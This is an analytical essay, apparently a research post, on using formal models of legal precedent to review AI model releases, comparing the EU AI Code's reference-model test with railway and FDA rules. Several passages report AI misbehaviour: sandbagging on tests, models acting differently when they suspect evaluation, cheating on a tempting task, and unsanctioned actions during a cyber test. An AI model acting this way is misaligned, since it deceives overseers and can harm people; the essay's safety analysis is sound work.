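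A human check of 220 random passages, with the models' labels hidden, agreed with those labels in 217 cases, or 98.6 percent. Agreement would probably be much lower on real documents. Zhang and Ashley kept a passage only if the models confirmed the intended factor and found no unrelated ones, which removed most of the debatable passages before the human check. Real opinions are also long, combine several factors, and report facts that the parties dispute.

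Comparing two cases with four factors each takes at least eight judgments. If each judgment had a 1.4 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about one comparison in ten would contain a mistake, and one mistake can be enough to change the result.

The 98.6 percent also measures agreement between people and language models. It doesn't show how often two lawyers would list the same factors for the same opinion, which Zhang and Ashley leave to a later study with several experts. For a safety organization, the rate of agreement between reviewers is perhaps the most important number to find out, and it takes little work to measure. Two reviewers could independently fill in the factors for twenty old files and compare their lists. If they disagree about a factor in a quarter of the files, its definition needs work before anyone relies on a precedent that includes it.

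Zhang and Ashley mainly wanted to know whether the factors can be detected inside a language model. They trained simple classifiers to detect each factor from the internal activity of three small open models as the models processed the passages. The classifiers separated passages with a factor from passages without it almost perfectly, for all 26 factors and all three models. But a classifier that only counted words and word pairs did nearly as well. The factors can apparently be identified from the passages' vocabulary, so the result can't show that the models represent the legal ideas behind them.

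They suggest that a better test would change the legal facts while keeping the wording much the same. For example, if someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures, a program that still reported "security measures" would be reacting to the words rather than the legal facts.

In the smallest model, the best single internal indicator for "the product could be reverse-engineered" was also the best one for "the defendant reverse-engineered it". Both factors concern reverse engineering, but the first is about whether it was possible and the second about whether it happened. Safety reviewers depend on the same distinction. A report that a model can disable its monitoring in a laboratory is very different from a report that it has done so in use, and a tool that confuses the two would wrongly treat each as a precedent for the other.

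### Can language models tell which differences matter?

If the factor lists are correct, the remaining work is to find the differences between two cases and decide which are serious. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models from 2025 on this. The researchers generated artificial pairs of cases with four factors each and gave the models CATO's hierarchy as a diagram. Each of the three tasks had 253 items, and a conventional program computed the correct answers from fixed rules.

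In the first task, the models had to list every distinction between the new case and the precedent. In the second, they had to decide whether a lawyer could emphasize a given distinction and whether the opponent could play it down, as in CATO. In the third, they had to list all the significant distinctions, meaning those that one side can emphasize and the other can't play down.

The rules also depend on whether each link in the hierarchy is strong or weak. A fact's weak support for a finding doesn't count if the same case contains an opposing fact with a strong link to that finding. A model therefore has to trace several paths through the diagram before it can answer.

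| Task | Lowest score with reasoning | Highest score with reasoning | Qwen3 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the distinctions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Judge one distinction | 64.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 92.1% (GPT-5) | 30.0% |
| List the significant distinctions | 11.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 34.0% (Qwen3) | 0% |

Strict scoring can't fully explain the low scores on the third task, where a list with one error counted as completely wrong. Two cases with four factors each have at most eight distinctions between them. If GPT-5 had judged each of eight distinctions correctly 92.1 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would have produced a perfect list for about 52 percent of the items. No model got above 34 percent, so keeping track of all the distinctions at once seems to have caused extra mistakes.

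In one recorded mistake, the defendant had won the precedent, and the two products in the new case were identical, a fact in the plaintiff's favor that the precedent lacked. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b classified this as a significant distinction because it missed a path in the diagram. The defendant in the precedent had used invasive techniques to get the information, which supports the same higher issue as identical products do, so the defendant in the new case could play the difference down.

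Models also wrote more when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (short pieces of text) for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of unproductive overthinking. An equally plausible explanation is that harder items take longer and cause more errors. Reasoning still helped overall, since Qwen3 scored 78.7 percent on the second task with it and 30 percent without it.

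Much stronger models have appeared since 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A reviewer who wants to use a current model for this job could generate a few hundred new pairs in the same way and test the model on them in an afternoon.

A reviewer doesn't need a language model to compare the cases, though. The program that produced the correct answers applies the rules without error once it has the factors and the hierarchy. It makes more sense to have a language model draft the list of factors from the documents, a person check each entry against its source, and an ordinary program compare the cases. This has the person check the step where mistakes are hardest to detect, because a comparison based on a wrong factor looks just as rigorous as one based on correct factors.

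## Safety rules that already rely on an approved predecessor

Regulators in several fields already let a company rely on an approved predecessor instead of proving everything again. Like the formal models, their rules have to specify which earlier systems can serve as precedents, how similar the new system has to be, and which differences defeat the claim. The rules also have to cover precedents that later turn out to be dangerous. The table compares the EU's rules for advanced AI models and for railways with the US rules for medical devices.

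| | EU code for AI models | EU railways | US medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be a precedent system? | A model whose risks the developer found acceptable after a full assessment, or one on the market before July 10, 2025 | A system that has proven safe in use and would still qualify for approval | A device legally on the market, often even if its maker has recalled it |
| Which similarities are necessary? | Same risk scenarios, benchmark scores no higher | Similar functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment | Same intended use |
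| Which differences defeat the claim? | Any known difference that could foreseeably raise the risk materially | Those that leave the new system less safe, unless the company adds safety measures | New technology that raises different safety questions or makes the device less safe |
| What if the precedent system later proves unsafe? | The developer has six months to find another or do the skipped work | It no longer qualifies as a reference for new changes | Earlier clearances normally stand |

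### The EU test for AI models

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for the most advanced general-purpose models because their capabilities could pose a risk of very large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. A company can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which came out on July 10, 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The people who led the drafting of that chapter assumed that the rules it covers would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

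The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lets a developer skip some checks on a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model", which is the precedent system. Siméon Campos's *The EU Code of Practice* describes this as a broad clause that helps keep the Code focused on frontier models. In Campos's example, a developer that has shown Claude Opus to be safe has little more to do for the smaller Sonnet and Haiku if it applies similar safeguards to them.

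A model can be a safe reference model for a particular risk if it meets these conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code came out, or the developer has put it through the full risk assessment, found its risks acceptable and sent a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, behavior and safeguards.
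- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The AI Office must have received the report but doesn't have to agree with it. The precedent is therefore the developer's own decision, as if a company in a lawsuit could cite its own opinion of an earlier case. Developers normally can't cite each other's models, because they would need all the information required to assess those models themselves, including the parameters. So each company builds up a private case base. Only approvals carry over, because the appendix has no rule that refusing one model requires refusing a similar but more dangerous one.

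The exception for older models allows precedents that nobody has assessed under the Code. The record only has to show that a company put the model on the market. This is close to the mistake of treating "caused no harm in its first year" as a reviewer's decision. However, a developer that has learned of a serious danger can't use the exception. The exception is of little use for today's largest models, because the most advanced models of July 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, are much weaker. But it could still cover a small, cheap model released now.

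### How the test compares with the formal models

A developer can rely on a reference model only if it first carries out a new risk identification and foresees no materially different way the new model could cause the risk. The formal models of precedent have no such step, because they compare features on a fixed list. A new AI model might match its predecessor on every listed feature but be the first that can copy itself to other computers. The risk identification is supposed to catch this kind of difference.

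Next, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must all be equal to or lower than those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. Let s(b, r) be the reference model's score on benchmark b, s(b, n) the new model's score, and ε the margin. The condition is

s(b, n) ≤ s(b, r) + ε for every benchmark b

If ε is zero, this is the a fortiori rule for dimensions, with higher scores counting against approval. As in that rule, a much lower score on one benchmark can't make up for a higher score on another.

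The margin is necessary because scores vary by chance. Suppose a developer compares two equally capable models on ten independent benchmarks. Without a margin, the new model would have to score no higher than the old one on all ten, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,024 if exact ties are rare. Samwald and colleagues also let the developer disregard a minor increase in capabilities if it doesn't materially increase the risk. This answers Bench-Capon and Atkinson's objection about trifles, but someone still has to decide which increases are minor. For example, a developer citing Claude Mythos 5 as the reference for Claude Opus 5 would have to argue that Opus 5's slightly higher virology score doesn't materially increase the risk.

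The Code also has a safety margin, which works in the opposite direction. The developer has to allow for measurement errors and for missing information about the reference model. Suppose each score has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 1.5 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of

√(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 points

The new model would have to score about 3.5 points lower for the developer to be 95 percent confident that it isn't more capable. The Code doesn't specify how to combine the two margins. A sensible reading is that a developer can ignore a small difference when the measurements are precise, but needs a clear gap when they aren't.

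Even precise scores can mislead. If both models answer nearly every question correctly, the benchmark can't show how much better the new one is. A new model that deliberately underperforms on a test will also look safer than it is. The Code requires developers to use methods that reduce this risk, but current methods can't rule it out.

Finally, there must be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher. The developer has to consider differences in architecture, capabilities, behavior, safeguards and "affordances", which include the tools and computing power available to the model.

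This is close to Prakken's condition that the set of relevant differences must be empty, but it is weaker, partly because the word "known" creates the same problem as a blank box in a trade-secret file. A developer that never checked whether users can remove the new model's safeguards more easily doesn't know of a difference. The safety margin and the risk identification should both cover some of these gaps, but neither requires the developer to assume the worst about every unchecked fact.

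The word "materially" also allows trade-offs. Suppose the new model can browse the web, which the reference model couldn't, and has a better filter for dangerous requests. In the a fortiori model, web access is a relevant difference however good the filter is. Under the Code, the developer could argue that the two changes together don't raise the risk. That may be true, but the developer needs evidence beyond the reference model's approval, because nobody had to weigh web access against a filter when assessing that model.

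The comparison applies to one risk at a time, much as Bench-Capon and Atkinson's method splits a case into issues. The Code names four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A new model could therefore be similarly safe for manipulation but still need a full review for cyberattacks. It could also have a different reference model for each risk. As with splitting a case into issues, this approach could miss a danger from combined capabilities unless a risk scenario includes it.

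### What a successful claim saves

If the new model passes the test, the developer doesn't have to:

- have independent outside experts evaluate the model for that risk;
- give outside evaluators free access to it after release for monitoring that risk, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards;
- send the AI Office an updated report every six months, provided that the model passes the test for every identified risk;
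- publish a summary of its report.

The last exemption is unclear because a model passes the test for a particular risk, and the publication rule doesn't specify how many risks it must pass for. A cautious reading would require all of them.

The developer still has to assess the risks, maintain appropriate safeguards and report serious incidents. It also has to send the AI Office a report on the new model that explains how both models meet their conditions. The exemptions therefore mostly remove checks by outsiders. This saves money when the claim is right, but it also removes some of the people most likely to notice when the claim is wrong. The AI Office then has to find the mistake from the developer's justification or through its own tests.

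Another exemption in the Code looks similar but has a different basis. A developer doesn't have to meet the Code's requirements for protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, even if that public model is unsafe. This is presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. So being weaker than a dangerous public model can justify lighter security, but it isn't evidence that the weaker model is safe to release.

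### When a reference model loses its status

A reference model can lose its status if, for example, an incident gives the developer good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. If a newer model relied on it, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. A change of rating alone, like the one Anthropic made in August 2026, may not remove a reference model's status if the model's risk is still acceptable.

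In the reason model, overruling a precedent doesn't affect the later decisions that followed it. The Code, however, requires the developer to reconsider the later model. This is safer, because a flaw in the reference model may well be present in models that resemble it.

Six months is a long time in an industry where Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and was already assessing Opus 5.5 in September. The six-month rule doesn't itself take the newer model off the market. But under other parts of the Code, a serious incident involving a similar model can require the developer to update the newer model's report sooner. If the developer no longer considers the newer model's risks acceptable, it has to take measures such as adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

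The Code is less clear about whether a similarly safe model can itself become a reference model. A reference model released after July 10, 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped outside testing arguably hasn't. But the assessment rules include the exemption from outside testing, so a developer could argue that its model completed everything the rules required.

If developers may compare each new model with only its immediate predecessor, small increases could add up. Suppose five successive models each score two points higher than the one before on a test of hacking ability, and the developer dismisses each increase as minor. The fifth model then scores ten points higher than the original reference model, although nobody has compared the two. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring a comparison with the last model that had outside testing.

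### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Little is publicly known about how developers have used the test for similarly safe models. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included a section on the test in a template for safety frameworks, so developers had reason to plan for it. But since a successful claim removes the duty to publish a summary of the model's report, developers could be using the test regularly without the public knowing.

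In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), Martino Lena argues that companies still partly define safety by their own criteria. They choose what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose that these are choices. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

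Under the test for similarly safe models, the developer picks the benchmarks and decides whether an increase is minor or a difference is material. It must justify its claim to the AI Office, which can demand documents and run its own evaluations. But the Office will find it hard to compare claims from different companies if each chooses its own benchmarks and cut-offs. A shared list of the benchmarks and differences considered, with the reasons for dismissing any increase, would help even if most of it stayed confidential.

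### Reference systems on the railways

Under the EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a company that makes a significant change to a railway has to identify the hazards and show that the risks are acceptable. It can do this by following a recognized code of practice, by comparing the changed system with a "reference system", or by estimating the risk directly. An independent assessor checks that the company applied the method correctly, but can't dictate which of the three the company uses.

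A reference system has to meet four requirements:

- It has proven in use to be acceptably safe, and would still qualify for approval in the country where the company wants to make the change.
- It has similar functions and interfaces.
- It operates under similar conditions.
- Its physical environment is similar.

A company can't cite a design that met only the standards of its day, because the old system must still qualify for approval. The Code for AI has a weaker safeguard, since a reference model's risks only need to be acceptable as far as the developer knows. The Code also doesn't require the reference model to have been in use, so a developer could assess its largest model, submit the report and cite that model as the reference for a smaller one released on the same day.

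Experience in use would be useful evidence about common failures of AI models, but it can't establish that very rare disasters won't happen. If a system has completed n independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly

3/n

After 3,000 successful runs, a failure rate of one in 1,000 is still plausible. For an AI model that criminals might misuse, the runs aren't independent, because one person who finds a way around the safeguards can share it with others.

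The comparison covers particular hazards. Suppose a barrier has worked safely for years at one level crossing, and a company wants to install it at another with similar traffic and weather. The new barrier has the same motor but receives its signals by radio instead of cable. The old barrier can serve as a reference for the hazard of motor failure. The radio is a deviation, so the company has to show that it is at least as safe as the cable. The company could cite another reference system that uses the same radio, follow a code of practice for radio signals, or estimate the risk.

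Two precedents together decided Tony Mason's case in the same way, each settling a different issue. Where there is a relevant difference, the company has more work to do, but the rest of the comparison still stands. If it can't show that the radio is as safe as the cable, it has to add safety measures for the radio.

It isn't always clear whether a difference is only a deviation or disqualifies the reference system. If the new crossing were in the mountains and the old one on the coast, somebody would have to judge whether ice and snow make the environments dissimilar. A formal model with the right dimensions would show the difference but couldn't determine how much of the old approval the difference affects.

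The company also takes on the safety requirements behind the old approval. If the old barrier was safe partly because workers inspected its motor every month, the new barrier may need monthly inspections too. The company derives these requirements from the old system's safety analysis or record and enters them in a hazard record, so the assessor can check that the new system meets them. AI reviews should adopt this rule. A developer who cites an approval that depended on a request filter should have to commit to a filter that works at least as well.

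Railway companies can't easily escape the rules by making many small changes. When a company judges whether a change is significant, it must also consider all safety-related changes to the same part of the railway since it last applied the full process (or, if later, since the regulation took effect). Under a rule like this, the five successive AI models with slightly higher hacking scores would trigger a full assessment once their combined increase became significant.

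The regulation requires people to report inadequate safety measures they discover while a company is assessing a change, although it has no six-month period for replacing a reference system that no longer qualifies. Anyone involved who discovers such a problem must tell the company making the change, which informs whoever is responsible for the measure. That person or firm must then warn everyone affected, including, as far as it knows, users of the same measure in other existing systems. An AI developer could give similar warnings if it kept a list of the models that share each filter or training method.

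The rules are more lenient than the Code in one respect. A company that relies on a reference system may limit its search for hazards to checking that the reference is relevant and identifying the deviations from it. This saves a lot of work on a well-understood barrier, but it would be a bad shortcut for AI models, because a new version may have abilities that don't correspond to any known change in its design. According to the regulation, companies often estimate risks directly when a change is complex or innovative.

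### Medical devices with recalled predecessors

Medicine has the longest experience with approval by precedent. Most medical devices that need a review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) go through a process called 510(k). The maker has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe and effective. Devices on sale before May 28, 1976, when the current system began, can also serve as predicates, much like AI models on the market before the Code.

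The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology is different, the maker has to show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the new technology doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. This last condition resembles the Code's requirement that the new model create no materially different risk scenario. A faster pump might pass based on laboratory tests, but a pump that chooses the dose itself raises questions that its predecessor didn't.

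In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court observed that the 510(k) process focuses on equivalence, not safety. A device that is as dangerous as its predecessor passes the comparison, so equivalence indicates safety only if the predecessor is safe.

A cleared device can become a predicate for the next one, so chains can grow long. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ASR XL, an artificial hip, back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Some of the early metal-on-metal hips in that ancestry had performed poorly and gone out of use. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without requiring a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it worldwide in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. Each step in such a chain can look reasonable even though the final device combines features that nobody has tested together in patients.

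In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), Kadakia and colleagues identified 156 devices that had gone through 510(k) and later had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. The FDA uses this class when a device could well cause serious injury or death. They found the predicates of 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 (44 percent) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

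That percentage covers only devices that were eventually recalled, so it doesn't show that recalled predicates are a warning sign. Kadakia and colleagues therefore also compared these devices with matched controls. Devices that relied on a recalled predicate were more than six times as likely to have a Class I recall later.

This doesn't prove that the new devices inherited the old faults. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, and matching can't remove every such difference. A recall may also concern a bad production batch or a fault that the maker has since corrected, in which case the design could still be a sound precedent. But the association is strong enough that a reviewer should at least find out why the predicate was unsafe and whether the new device shares the cause.

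US law doesn't require that in every case. A device can't serve as a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found that it violates certain rules. A recall by the maker, even a Class I recall, doesn't automatically disqualify it, and the FDA doesn't automatically reopen the clearances of devices that relied on it. In draft guidance from September 2023, the FDA recommended but didn't require that makers choose predicates without unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. The Code's six-month rule is much better on this point, as long as developers admit when a reference model has lost its status.

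### Reusing safety arguments in engineering

Engineers have also tried to use case-based reasoning to reuse old safety work more systematically. Ruiz, Habli and Espinoza proposed this for avionics in *Towards a Case-Based Reasoning Approach for Safety Assurance Reuse* (2012). Hadj-Mabrouk applied the idea to railway software in *Case-Based Reasoning for Safety Assessment of Critical Software*, using past analyses of software errors to help experts assess new programs.

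Case-based reasoning of this kind usually has four steps. Engineers retrieve the past cases most similar to the new one, reuse their solutions, revise those solutions to fit, and store the result for next time. The past cases suggest ideas but don't force any outcome. Similarity scores are less dangerous for finding ideas than for justifying approval, because an engineer can discard a poor match. The greater danger is that the old analysis looks complete when the match is good. If it overlooked a hazard, an engineer who adapts it may overlook the same one.

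The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996, shows how reuse can fail even when the earlier work was careful. Its guidance system reused software from Ariane 4, which had flown successfully. The software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format with a limited range. The Ariane 4 engineers had checked which conversions could overflow and left this one unprotected because the value could not get too large on their rocket. Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained horizontal speed much faster. The value overflowed, the guidance units shut down, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence.

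The engineers knew about the different flight path, which was a relevant difference, but they had lost sight of why the old software was safe. The board that investigated the accident found that the decision to leave the conversion unprotected wasn't explained in the program's code, and that the volume of other documents effectively hid it from outside reviewers. Nobody had tested the guidance system with Ariane 5's flight path before the launch.

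## A worked example: precedents for releasing an AI model

An invented archive of two decisions is enough to show how the formal models would handle AI releases. A company's reviewers describe each AI model by six factors, three that favor approval (a1 to a3) and three that favor holding the model back (h1 to h3). The reviewers approved the first model, P1, and held back the second, P2.

| Factor | Favors | P1: approved | P2: held back |
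|---|---|---|---|
| a1: safeguards withstood outside testing | Approval | present | |
| a2: only vetted users get access | Approval | | |
| a3: monitoring with a proven response | Approval | present | present |
| h1: internet access | Holding back | present | present |
| h2: completes network attacks unaided in tests | Holding back | | present |
| h3: signs of different behavior under test | Holding back | | |

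Each file also contains the kind of explanation the Ariane code lacked. The reviewers approved P1 because its safeguards withstood outside testing, and held back P2 because it could complete network attacks unaided. In the reason model, P1 therefore ranks a1 above h1 and P2 ranks h2 above a3, and these rankings don't conflict.

### Four new releases

Suppose four more models come up for review.

| Factors in the new release | A fortiori model | Reason model |
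|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, a3, h1 | Must approve | Must approve |
| a1, h1 | Open | Must approve |
| a3, h2 | Open | Must hold back |
| a1, a3, h1, h2 | Open | Open |

The release with a1, a2, a3 and h1 has every factor that favored approval in P1, adds vetted users, and has no new hazard, so P1 requires its approval under both models of precedent.

The release with only a1 and h1 has no monitoring. This is a relevant difference from P1 in the a fortiori model. It isn't one in the reason model, because the reviewers gave only the safeguards as their reason.

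The release with a3 and h2 is P2 without internet access, a change a developer might well try after a refusal. The a fortiori model allows the reviewers to reach a different decision. In the reason model, however, the network attacks were enough to justify refusing P2, so the reviewers must still refuse when the AI model is disconnected.

Under both models, reviewers can either approve the release with a1, a3, h1 and h2 or hold it back, but the reason model restricts the reasons they can give. If they approve it because of the monitoring (a3), they rank a3 above h1 and h2 together. This would contradict P2, because h2 alone outranked a3 in P2, and internet access (h1) can only strengthen the case for holding back. They can approve it because of the safeguards (a1), since no earlier decision weighed a1 against network attacks (h2). They can also hold it back because of the network attacks,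 but not because of internet access alone, which ranked below a1 in P1.

The six factors can combine in 64 ways. In the a fortiori model, P1 forces approval in the four combinations where a1 and a3 are present and h2 and h3 are absent, whatever the other two factors are. P2 forces refusal in the four combinations where h1 and h2 are present and a1 and a2 are absent. The reason model does not require a3 to match P1 or h1 to match P2, so each precedent settles eight combinations. Together, the two precedents settle 8 combinations in the a fortiori model and 16 in the reason model, leaving reviewers to judge the other 56 and 48 respectively.

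In the reason model, a decision on the open release would settle eight more cases if the reviewers gave a1 alone or h2 alone as the reason. If they approved the release because of a1, they would have to approve any later model with a1 unless it showed signs of behaving differently under test, even if it had no monitoring and anyone could use it.

Such a case could easily come up, because a new version can gain the ability to attack networks very quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to compromise the network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew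 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). If a successor to P1 made the same jump and nothing else changed, P1 would no longer force the successor's approval.

### One missing fact

Suppose a new AI model has a1, a3 and h1, exactly like P1, and lacks a2 and h2, but nobody has checked for h3, signs that it behaves differently under test. If h3 is absent, P1 requires approval under both models of precedent. If h3 is present, the case is open. The reviewers should therefore test for h3. If they also didn't know whether the users were vetted, they could ignore that question, because P1 was approved without vetted users.

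If a new model has P2's factors, P2 forces a refusal whether or not h3 is also present. The reviewers can therefore put off paying for the h3 test until the developer has fixed something else.

### Adding a test score

Suppose the company also gives every model a set of hard biology questions, and a higher score counts against approval. P1 scored 40 percent and P2 scored 62 percent. A new model with P1's factors scores 44 percent. In the a fortiori model, the four extra points are a relevant difference from P1, so the case is open.

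If P1's reviewers had written that a score of up to 50 percent was acceptable, P1 would force approval at 44 percent in Prakken's model with complete rules. At 55 percent, reviewers could again decide either way.

The score weakens P2 as well. A model that has all of P2's factors but scores 55 percent in biology is slightly less worrying than the one in P2, so the a fortiori model no longer requires a refusal. This is absurd, because a lower biology score doesn't make a network attack less dangerous. P2's reviewers could prevent this result by stating that their refusal applies at any score, or the company could treat biology and hacking as separate issues.

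### Features that change sides or interact

All these results depend on the six factors, and a list like this may describe an AI model poorly. One reason is that a feature may not always favor the same side. The ability to attack networks unaided is a hazard in a model for the general public, but a company testing its own defenses may want it.

P2 had no vetted users, so it doesn't force the reviewers to hold back a model that only vetted security teams can use. They can approve it and give a2 as the reason. But a2 would then outrank h2 in later cases, which may include one where a developer offers the same ability to anyone who has passed an identity check. It would be better to define a separate factor for release to security teams, or to keep a separate case base for such releases.

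Factors can also interact. Network attacks and internet access, for example, are more dangerous together than either is alone. In July 2026, AISI was testing how well Claude Mythos 5 could attack a simulated network. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access, to mirror a real attacker's tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

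The formal models handle this kind of interaction fairly well. If the reviewers had approved one AI model with a1 and h1, and another with a1 and h2, neither approval would require them to approve a model with a1, h1 and h2, because each precedent lacked one of the hazards. A reviewer has to consider the two hazards together at least once before any precedent can force reviewers to approve a model with both.

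However, it may be hard to find out how dangerous a combination is. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened the controls on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). That makes the tests safer, but a test without open internet access shows less about what a model would do with that access.

The models are much worse at handling interactions between safeguards, such as encryption that stops a filter from reading requests. A similar problem could arise here if the company turns off some safeguards for vetted users whose work requires it. P1 would still force approval of the release with a1, a2, a3 and h1. The reviewers can avoid this mistake by recording a1 only if the safeguards withstood testing in the form the new users will get.

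Monitoring has a similar problem, because how well it works depends partly on the AI model being monitored. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. A monitor that worked on P1 may miss what P1's successor does, so the reviewers would have to test it again on the new model before recording a3.

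### Abilities that nobody listed

A new model may have a dangerous ability, such as directing hundreds of other AI agents for a week, for which the company has no factor. P1 could still force the company to approve the model.

This problem is worse for AI than for most engineering. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, whereas traditional engineers work from a precise specification.

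The best remedy is to search for new abilities before comparing any files, as the EU's test for similarly safe models requires. The reviewers could then add a seventh factor, h4, for a worrying ability that isn't on the list. Neither precedent had h4, so P1 could never force the approval of a new model that has it.

The extra factor doubles the number of combinations to 128. In the reason model, P1 still forces approval in only 8 of them, all without h4. P2 now forces a refusal in 16 instead of 8, because h4 can only make a model like P2 worse. The added hazard makes the archive more cautious without any change to the old decisions. Once the reviewers understand the new ability, they should give it its own factor. Otherwise, after they have approved one model with h4, a completely different danger could be counted as the same factor.

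Reviewers also have an advantage over judges here. A judge can't recover a fact that nobody recorded in an old trade-secret dispute, but if the company has kept P1, its reviewers can run the new test on it and add the missing result. They can only test for things they think of, though, so this reply reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Who defines the factors?

A developer who chooses the factors can decide the case. For example, a new model with a1, a3, h1 and h3 is an open case, but if the developer persuades the reviewers to drop h3 from the list, its listed factors exactly match P1's and they have to approve it.

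A developer can also escape a precedent by adding a factor. Suppose an AI model has the same factors as P2, but its developer proposes a new factor in favor of approval, such as a published policy on acceptable use. P2 lacked that factor, so it no longer requires a refusal, and under the reason model a reviewer may approve the new AI model because of the policy. Developers will therefore want the list of factors to include few hazards and many safeguards.

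Developers can get much the same result by choosing which test to report, without changing the list. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A developer whose model could do the same but couldn't complete Zero Energy, a harder test, might report only the Zero Energy result and leave h2 blank.

The factor for safeguards, a1, is just as vague. The UK government's announcement of AISI's first report on AI trends, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, acknowledged that testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they had tested, though the time they needed to find a general way around them had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. On a strict reading, none of those systems had a1, but on a loose one, a developer could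 claim it after hiring testers for an afternoon. The definition should specify how skilled the testers are, how long they get, and what counts as a bypass.

Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outside firms check whether each safety case is complete and consistent, and whether its evidence is authentic. These reviewers could also control the list of factors and choose the tests. Developers could still suggest changes, but the reviewers would decide on them before knowing which pending application would benefit, and would apply each change to the old files too. This seems to answer the objection well, as long as the reviewers have enough access to the model to notice what the developer left out.

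### When a model notices the test

Even with good definitions, a file may be wrong because a model can behave differently in a test than in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that overseers rely on are weakening. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

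It isn't obvious that reviewers should record h3 for such a model. A model's reasoning can include the question of whether it's in a test without changing what the model does. If such reasoning were enough for h3, nearly every new model might soon have it, and P1 would rarely force another approval.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws this distinction and criticizes Anthropic for saying little about the size of the effect. In Anthropic's audits, 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 received a high score for awareness of the test, compared with 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. A high score means that the model's internal activity seemed to connect this awareness to something the model chose to do. It doesn't reveal what the model would have chosen otherwise.

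To find that out, someone has to change what the model believes about the test and compare the results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
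| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

peralice calls the results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work, and the table covers only one task. But they show how precedent could mislead a reviewer. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 in both columns, so a comparison of the scores alone would make it the safer model. Yet only Fable 5.2 changed its behavior much when it read about the benchmark. Even its 34 percent may be too low as an estimate of real use, because a model can suspect a test without reading that line.

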